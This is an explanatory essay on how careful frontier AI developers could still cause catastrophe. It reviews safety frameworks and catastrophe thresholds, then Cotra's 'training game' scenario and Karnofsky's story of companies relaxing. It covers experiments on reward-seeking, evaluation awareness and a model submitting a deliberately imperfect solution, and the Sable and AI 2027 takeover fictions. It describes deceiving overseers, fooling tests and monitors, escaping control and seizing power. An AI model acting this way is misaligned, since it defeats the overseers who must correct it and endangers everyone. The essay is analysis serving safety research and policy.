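# How careful frontier AI development could lead to catastrophe

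## What careful development involves and where it can fail

Frontier AI development is the training and release of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies do it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leading developers acknowledge in their policies that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. They test for these dangers and build safeguards against them. Even a company that does this sincerely could cause a catastrophe, or fail to prevent one, partly because of the way companies make models.

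### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and a training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model has wide knowledge but no settled manner, and will continue a threatening letter as readily as a physics lecture. Engineers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers until it imitates them. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Much of this practice now prepares models to work as agents, which use tools over many steps with little supervision. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an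 account of an international scientific review, recent gains come increasingly from refinement after pretraining.

Engineers choose the data and rewards used to train a model, but they don't write its behavior line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it learned. They use evaluations, which test what a model can do (could it help a novice make a known pathogen?) or what it tends to do (does it deceive the people overseeing it?). Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which the model should have no outside effects. A model may do poorly only because the testers gave it too few tools or attempts, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. OpenAI starts with cheap automated tests and adds expert testers and outside evaluators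 when it needs stronger evidence.

Developers release AI models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research inside sandboxes, internal deployment under close monitoring, and external deployment with protections against misuse and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Internal deployment deserves more attention than it gets, because employees use a new model before the public does, sometimes through tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

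Once customers have access, the developer watches what they do with it. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) set out a plan with four layers:

- controls on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers as they pass
- slower and more thorough checks afterwards
- detection of any successful bypass, followed by a rapid repair

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting defence in depth, a strategy that layers safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. Each layer should catch some of what the previous one let through.

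OpenAI no longer assumes that danger begins at release. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls the ideal aspirational because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

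### What a safety framework promises

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required protections. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company must have the corresponding protections in place before it goes further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm. In self-improvement, one sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, safeguards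 must cover development as well as release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

That clause became relevant in 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after a model named Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. Given suitable tools, Astra needed no step-by-step human direction to discover flaws that nobody had known about in many strongly defended systems, and to write working attacks that used them. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for the release. The halt therefore lasts only until OpenAI itself decides that its safeguards suffice. Its leadership can approve or reject its internal safety group's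 recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Anthropic's policy shows how such a promise can change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as public targets it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments.

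*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), an outside assessment, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor already promises. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" even for serious decisions such as a pause. For loss of control, they mostly described open research directions rather than protections. The study measured written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study.

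The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The best grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-. The panel found that four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. The grades are expert judgements about companies. They do not measure how safely a particular model behaves, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes.

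Because standards are this unsettled, "careful" is best defined by conduct. A careful developer tests its models before and during use, follows a published safety framework and acts on what it finds, though critics dispute whether any company today qualifies. The definition allows for mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that others lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal, published the lapses and changed the policy, in part by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A critic could see that change as learning from experience or as loosening the policy, and the facts are consistent with both.

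### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. Companies, legislators and researchers set very different thresholds for it. The lowest is in an act that California passed in September 2025, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), which sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The highest is in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025).

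| Where the definition appears | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| SB 53, in the copy from AGORA | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident |
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
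| Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems"; no figure |
| Textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery still possible |

OpenAI appears twice because it wrote one document to comply with the law and the other to reflect its own priorities. Anthropic also covers legal compliance in separate documents. A serious accident could therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but be far less severe than the harms for which a developer built its strongest protections.

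Under SB 53, an event also counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. All developers of these models, regardless of revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

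### The sources and shapes of disaster

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, trace AI catastrophes to four sources.

- Malicious use, where people set out to do harm. Their historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. A capable model could give such a group skills it lacks.
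- An AI race, where competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand decisions over to them, although nobody gains from the result.
- Organisational risks, where complicated systems and ordinary human failings combine, as at Chernobyl and in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An AI company might leak a model by mistake, lose it to thieves or silence an employee who saw the problem.
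- Rogue AIs, where the trouble lies in the model. It may pursue a flawed measure of success to an extreme, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive its overseers.

A developer has the most influence over the last two. It can make misuse harder, but it cannot control who attacks, and a race can continue after it leaves.

Three further terms overlap with the categories in this list. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor any user intended. Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with a model. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could result from an accident or from misuse, such as someone releasing an uncontrollable agent on purpose. OpenAI officially uses the term more loosely, to also include any autonomous act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A theft by an agent that staff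 shut down within the hour would therefore count. Grey and Segerie sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and treat accidents as something that makes all three worse. As their scheme implies, a well-behaved model can still be part of an accident.

Catastrophes also differ in how they build up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the act of an AI far more capable than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, insecure systems and economic shocks, gradually weaken institutions and markets until a modest trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis by reasoning about how connected systems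 fail. The argument establishes a possible route to catastrophe but includes no estimate of its likelihood.

Safety frameworks are much better suited to decisive catastrophes than to accumulative ones. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. Gradual harm to which dozens of models contributed might never cross a threshold for any of them. Decisive catastrophes are still difficult to handle because they arrive faster than the developer can test and respond. An accumulative collapse could be just as quick at the end.

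### Four places where care can fail

Safety tests can miss dangers in a model. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for unknown ones. Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A clean result is then weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and a developer who trusts it may release a dangerous model in good faith.

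Testing an agent for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. To learn whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it try, and only the sandbox keeps the attempt from reaching other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, lists tighter security for research environments among the company's responses.

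Four layers of protection work much better than one if they fail for different reasons, but a single fault can disable several at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure. AI models may become a shared weakness of this kind. Anthropic expects that they could come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and a deceptive model could then corrupt both that research and the evidence it produces.

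The danger can also come from outside the company. A thief may copy the weights, or a rival may release a similar model without the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many groups have the same dangerous ability, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

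## A company that tests its model and trains away each fault

A developer that catches its model lying or cheating usually trains it further. Engineers create situations likely to elicit the fault, penalise the model when it occurs, and then run fresh tests. If the fault appears less often, the model may have stopped committing it, or it may have learned to avoid it only when people would notice. *Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) describes how the second possibility could lead to a takeover by a model that had passed every safety test its makers could devise.

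### The Magma scenario

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma's method is human feedback on diverse tasks, meaning reinforcement learning on a great variety of hard problems, with rewards that come from people's judgements and from automatic scores. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

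- AI companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can without stopping before those models could defeat humanity.
- The method scales, so that bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce an AI that can advance science by itself.
- Companies make a naive safety effort. They work hard on everyday behaviour but take only the most basic steps against a takeover.

Cotra considers the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two as a starting point for analysis, without claiming they are true. For simplicity, her scenario also has Alex learn in one enormous training run and then enter a world that AI has barely changed, though she expects real progress to be slower and more continuous.

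Magma seems careful in many respects. It wants Alex to be honest, law-abiding and helpful, and it holds back release until Alex meets its standards. Raters reward good conduct. In some games Alex gets a seemingly unseen chance to cheat, and winning that way may earn much less reward than losing honestly. When researchers notice a fault, they form a theory of its cause, change the training data or the rewards, retrain Alex, and test it on new temptations. Cotra expects this routine to remove the faults that people can understand and test for, until Alex no longer behaves badly in any of Magma's tests.

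The problem starts when raters make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. Modern raters have blind spots too, and might reward a change that makes a supply chain cheaper to run day to day without noticing that it also makes the chain more vulnerable to a rare shortage. To exploit such errors, Alex needs situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, how people train it and what they reward. Cotra thinks a model able to do AI research would have plenty of it, much as an English student knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

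She calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game": Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly disregards Magma's intent wherever that earns more reward. Suppose honesty earns a reward *h* in some situation and deception earns *d*. A model that always picks whichever earns more gets max(*h*, *d*), which is never less than *h*. Always being honest therefore earns as much only if deception never earns more in any training situation where the model could spot the chance. This assumes that the model predicts both rewards correctly. A model that deceives clumsily would do worse than an honest one, so the argument applies most strongly to very capable systems.

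Magma's repairs change what Alex must learn to get away with misbehavior, but they don't remove the incentive to misbehave. More thoughtful raters give Alex a reason to learn what fools them, and artificial temptations give it a reason to learn to tell them from real ones. Penalties also leave some of the incentive in place. Suppose a forbidden act earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 9 points if somebody does. Alex gains on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 points lowers that threshold to 1%, but Alex still gains from acts that nobody can detect.

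Rewards alone don't determine what a network learns. Some of Cotra's colleagues in the field suggested to her that honesty or obedience might be simpler to learn than deception, and might persist even if deception earned slightly more reward. She finds this unpersuasive because it assumes that training is powerful enough to produce a model that can do science, yet happens to be too weak to teach it the deception that earns more. Her argument depends on rewards outweighing simplicity, and in 2022 she had no experiment showing that they would.

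While Alex stays in the lab, its deceptions do little harm. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to do research. The copies design better chips, improve their own training and earn money to buy more computers, so Magma can run more and better copies. Magma's staff lose track of the details, as a person from 1700 would if they watched a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff keep giving rewards but can judge only coarse results, such as whether profits are rising.

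At that point, Cotra argues, seizing control becomes the best way to secure reward. Alex cannot get the maximum reward every time while people do the scoring, because giving full marks to everything would teach it nothing. Once the copies could defeat their overseers, taking over the scoring would bring more reward than good work. A model with some other aim would reach the same conclusion, since people who can retrain it or shut it down could stop it from achieving almost any aim. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, the penalty would encourage the model to wait until an attempt could not fail.

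Larger models usually apply their training more reliably in new situations, which helps with faults such as offensive speech. In this scenario, this makes matters worse, because Alex applies in the outside world exactly what it learned in the lab. Cotra concludes that a company deeply concerned with safety in general, but not with takeover in particular, might deploy such a model and believe it had acted responsibly.

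### Why a company would relax

Cotra's scenario assumes that Magma's safety effort is naive. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how sensible people could end up making such an effort. Holden Karnofsky, who was Cotra's manager when she wrote her essay, describes the failure as happening across many companies and over a longer period, with warnings along the way.

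Karnofsky's story opens with customer service systems that give false information, insult people or explain how to do something illegal. Companies train against these faults, which become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market ensures safety because nobody buys an unsafe product. Later systems do scientific research and manage money. Some fake data to make their algorithms look better, and others break into bank accounts to meet a profit target. Companies train against these faults too, and the number of known incidents falls again. In his account, the systems are learning to look further ahead, because a theft that people discover a year later can still bring a penalty.

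Karnofsky then imagines an argument inside a company. One employee points to a chart showing that incidents fall as models become more powerful, and extrapolates that a big enough model would have none. A colleague replies that smarter models would also be better at avoiding detection. Recorded incidents would fall under either explanation, so even a steep decline doesn't show which is right. Better evidence would have to come from a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as an examination of the model's internal workings. The company in his scenario has tried this, but after a week its specialists still can't explain why one system stole money.

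Because the evidence supports both sides equally, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The worried employee wants the company to show that the risk is low before it continues. The other wants proof of danger before it stops, and argues that stopping would only give the lead to a less cautious competitor. Versions of this debate recur at many companies, and development usually continues. Later warnings are severe, such as an AI robbing a bank after AIs working there switch off its security system. But by the time investigators diagnose an incident, better models have replaced the one responsible, and the economy depends on them more than before.

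Karnofsky uses two comparisons to distinguish problems that a single test result can hide. The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping well, and a model could likewise appear honest by hiding its dishonesty. King Lear's daughters behaved lovingly until he gave them his kingdom, and a model could likewise behave entirely well while people control it but act differently once it has power. No test can reproduce that change convincingly, because the testers remain in charge throughout.

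Companies could limit the damage by dividing tasks between systems, for example by letting one system propose a trade while a separate, simpler program carries it out after a person approves. This would block several of the incidents in the story. It also takes time, and a long run of good results makes the delay harder to justify. Karnofsky doesn't present his story as a forecast, and he says the case for worrying about misaligned AI is far from conclusive. Even if training worked perfectly, he adds, a government could steal a model or customers could use one to develop weapons.

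### Whether rewarded models want reward

Cotra's and Karnofsky's accounts both rely heavily on the idea that a model trained on reward will pursue reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes this idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. If rewarded for eating pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward than eat the pizza.

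The objection rests on how training works. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the training program changes the weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action, and R is the reward. The expression after the multiplication sign is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action likelier. Reward sets the size of the push. Nothing in the formula requires the model to represent reward, let alone to value it, and a model could become excellent at eating pizza by acquiring a taste for pizza.

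In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods of this family, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards. His argument shows that training on reward needn't produce a model that wants reward, but it doesn't show how often such training does. It also answers only part of Cotra's case, since she allows that Alex might develop quite different aims and argues that most of them would still favour a takeover. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

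### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may be trying to do what its developer wants or what its grader, the process that scores its work, rewards. It behaves the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told these motives apart by changing what the model believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

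They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each belief they generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though the belief were true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes, and a second copy on the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. For a feature *f*, the measure is

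gap = R(grader wants *f*, leadership wants the opposite) − R(leadership wants *f*, grader wants the opposite),

where R is the share of answers that contain the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons the team used log-odds instead of plain percentages, because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers taught the models the grader's preference instead of stating it in the prompt, because a capable model might have taken a stated preference for a test and given the answer it thought the testers wanted. They taught more than one preference because a model that learned only one might have assumed that users shared it. They also checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model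 was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the team attributes to weak training of that model.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each of the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew between the early and late checkpoints. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

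They then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and it can finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

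The 87% figure can be misleading, because the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader rewards honesty. It then usually gave up the task, even though it had read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This comes close to meeting Turner's criterion of pursuing reward without the task. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

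A similar change appeared in models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. The gap for Kimi K2.5 rose less, from 2 points to 15. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Cheating for reward can spread to sabotage, as the section on training faults describes.

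*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in too many ways for this one attempt to show why, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

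### Why varied training may favour the grader

One possible cause is the variety of the training. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should become dominant. Working out what the grader will reward helps a model earn reward in almost every task, while a shortcut that works in one kind of task earns reward only there. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

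Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

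That prediction is awkward for a company like Magma. Cotra lists more varied training among the obvious safety measures, because it stops a model from relying on a bad habit that happened to be rewarded in one setting. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the same measure could strengthen a habit that is rewarded in every setting. A developer would then see fewer small faults while the underlying problem got worse. Nobody has yet shown this happening across the full training of a released model.

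### Suspecting a test

The scenario requires Alex to know that people are testing it, and real models have come closer to meeting this condition. In 2022 Cotra judged that GPT-3, then a leading model, had little situational awareness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

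A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. If it had the same suspicion in real use, it might behave equally well there, and its good test results would then be informative.

Models don't always write such thoughts down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. The model then behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting what it did.

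Anthropic also recorded a small case of the concealment that Cotra and Karnofsky predict. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. This incident alone doesn't establish that earlier penalties taught the model to do this.

### How far good behaviour carries over

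If alignment training reliably gave models good values, they would behave well whether or not they suspected a test, and the later steps of the scenario would not follow. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. They worked with older Claude models and trained one to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is very different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

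The same study found that Magma's kind of repair, training directly on cases like those in the test, raised the model's score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits. This is roughly what Cotra and Karnofsky would expect of a patch. Teaching the model the reasons for good conduct generalized better than training it on the conduct alone, which suggests a better approach than patching.

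OpenAI has reported a similar success with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and a willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. After training, the model behaved better in subjects the training hadn't covered, and requests to play a harmful character were less likely to corrupt it. The gains were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

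Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more cautious in a December 2026 update on his team's priorities. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, which show that some training carries over but not how a developer could predict which training will. Better scores alone can't show that training has carried over, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty will do well on it.

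### Which steps have support

The early steps in Cotra's argument now have experimental support. Reinforcement learning can make a model put what its grader rewards ahead of what its developer wants, at least in the o3 run, and current models have enough information about testing to identify a situation as a possible test. The evidence is strongest for models without safety training, so it applies less directly to products that have been through a developer's full training process.

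The claim that penalties teach a model patience is less well supported. A model that cares about its grader has a reason to hide faults, and the Mythos incident shows that a model can hide them. But none of these studies followed a frontier model through repeated rounds of patching to see whether its faults disappeared or became harder to find. A developer that keeps its old checkpoints could attempt this experiment, which would bear directly on the debate in Karnofsky's company.

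Companies already use agents for much of their own research, so the decline in oversight has a realistic starting point. How far it will go depends on choices they have not yet made. The final step, in which a model seizes control because that best secures its reward or some other aim, remains conjecture. Breaking a promise in a coding exercise is very different from planning a coup, and only argument supports the inference from one to the other.

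Cotra expected that last step to be hard to test. Researchers can't safely place a model in a situation where humanity is really vulnerable, so people who expect a takeover and people who don't could interpret the same results in opposite ways for years. The earlier steps are easier to check. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking in checkpoints during training, as well as after deployment.

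## Sudden loss of control in two published scenarios

Magma's staff lose control gradually, as copies of Alex take over work that nobody can follow any more. Two well-known scenarios from 2025 describe a faster loss of control. One is in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other is *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Both are fiction, and in both the AI company tests and monitors its models.

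### Sable

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's story begins in the near future, when the company Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, and does most of its reasoning in an internal code instead of English. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve famous math problems.

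Galvanic has other AI systems supervise Sable and tests it with honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave apparently unseen. Neither check raises an alarm that stops the run. The supervisors can't fully read a private code. Sable is also more capable when it uses more machines, so any test on fewer machines measures a weaker system than the one that runs that night.

During the run, Sable works out that it could achieve more of what it wants if it were free of Galvanic. It manipulates its further training to strengthen this aim. Copies of Sable later escape the company's control unnoticed. They create a virus, and people desperate for a cure give Sable computing power and physical resources. Sable uses these to become far more intelligent, and its projects eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

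Until the copies got out, Galvanic could have ended the danger by switching off its own machines. After that, a shutdown would have left the copies running, and nobody knew to look for them. The pandemic made recovery even harder, because people came to believe they could not survive without the AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic careful on purpose. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that readers might otherwise have blamed the outcome on a cynical portrait of AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse. Another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, describes what more caution would have involved. Galvanic could have connected fewer processors, or waited years for a mature science of alignment. A company worried enough would have shut Sable down at the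 first warning signs. It might have tried a few other plans, but it would have given up if the signs kept coming back. Galvanic and Magma both make the mistake of trying cleverer ideas until the signs stop.

The story's speed depends heavily on Sable's sudden gain in ability, which leaves Galvanic without a slightly weaker model to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a slow version of events. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they write that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself, and that a direct leap to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) is entirely plausible. The video channel AI in Context retold the story without the long-term memory or the parallel scaling. It says in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it dropped the memory for simplicity, and that more capable versions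 of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. This change weakens the case for an abrupt start, because companies usually anticipate more capable versions of existing technology.

### AI 2027

In "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, AI improves through a series of steps rather than a single leap. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each model to help build and align the next. OpenBrain improves its algorithms three times as fast with Agent-2 as it would without AI, and four times as fast with Agent-3. By September 2027, Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress every week. A Chinese competitor, which has stolen Agent-2, is a few months behind.

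OpenBrain tests Agent-3 for honesty and trains it against the faults the tests reveal. Agent-3 fabricates fewer results as training goes on, but the staff can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Karnofsky's chart of falling incidents has the same ambiguity. People can't keep up with Agent-4, so Agent-3 monitors it. But Agent-4 is more capable than Agent-3 and thinks in an internal code that Agent-3 struggles to interpret. Agent-4 also does much of the research on how to align its successor, Agent-5, so research meant to prevent flaws in Agent-5 could instead pass on Agent-4's.

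Unlike Galvanic, OpenBrain gets a clear warning before it is too late. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. It also does better on some alignment tasks after they add random noise to its network, as though it had been trying to do them badly. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. As the Chinese company catches up, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

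In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. The staff apply quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the people who could shut it down. It helps build a robot economy and reaches a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and researchers replace Agent-4 with models whose reasoning they can read.

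The vote is therefore the last good opportunity to recover, although nobody in the story can know that. After it, each month of dependence on Agent-5 makes a shutdown more disruptive and people less willing to consider one. Better tests might have saved Galvanic, but OpenBrain mainly lacked a rule, agreed in advance, for what to do when a test gives worrying but inconclusive results and a competitor is close behind.

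The co-authors have since changed their dates. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median estimates were already somewhat later when they published. At the end of 2025 they released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one did, mainly because they expected AI to help less in the years before then. More recent evidence has moved their forecasts in the other direction. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that by November 2026 their latest updates again pointed to a singularity, or runaway technological change, fairly soon. These revisions concern the timing, and although a slower pace would give OpenBrain longer to examine each model, the problem of letting a suspect model align its successor would remain.

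### Three causes of suddenness

The Sable scenario illustrates a jump in capability. A model may gain a new ability partway through training, or when it runs on much more hardware, and the last test result then no longer shows what the model can do. A developer can reduce this danger by testing throughout training and at the scale of real use.

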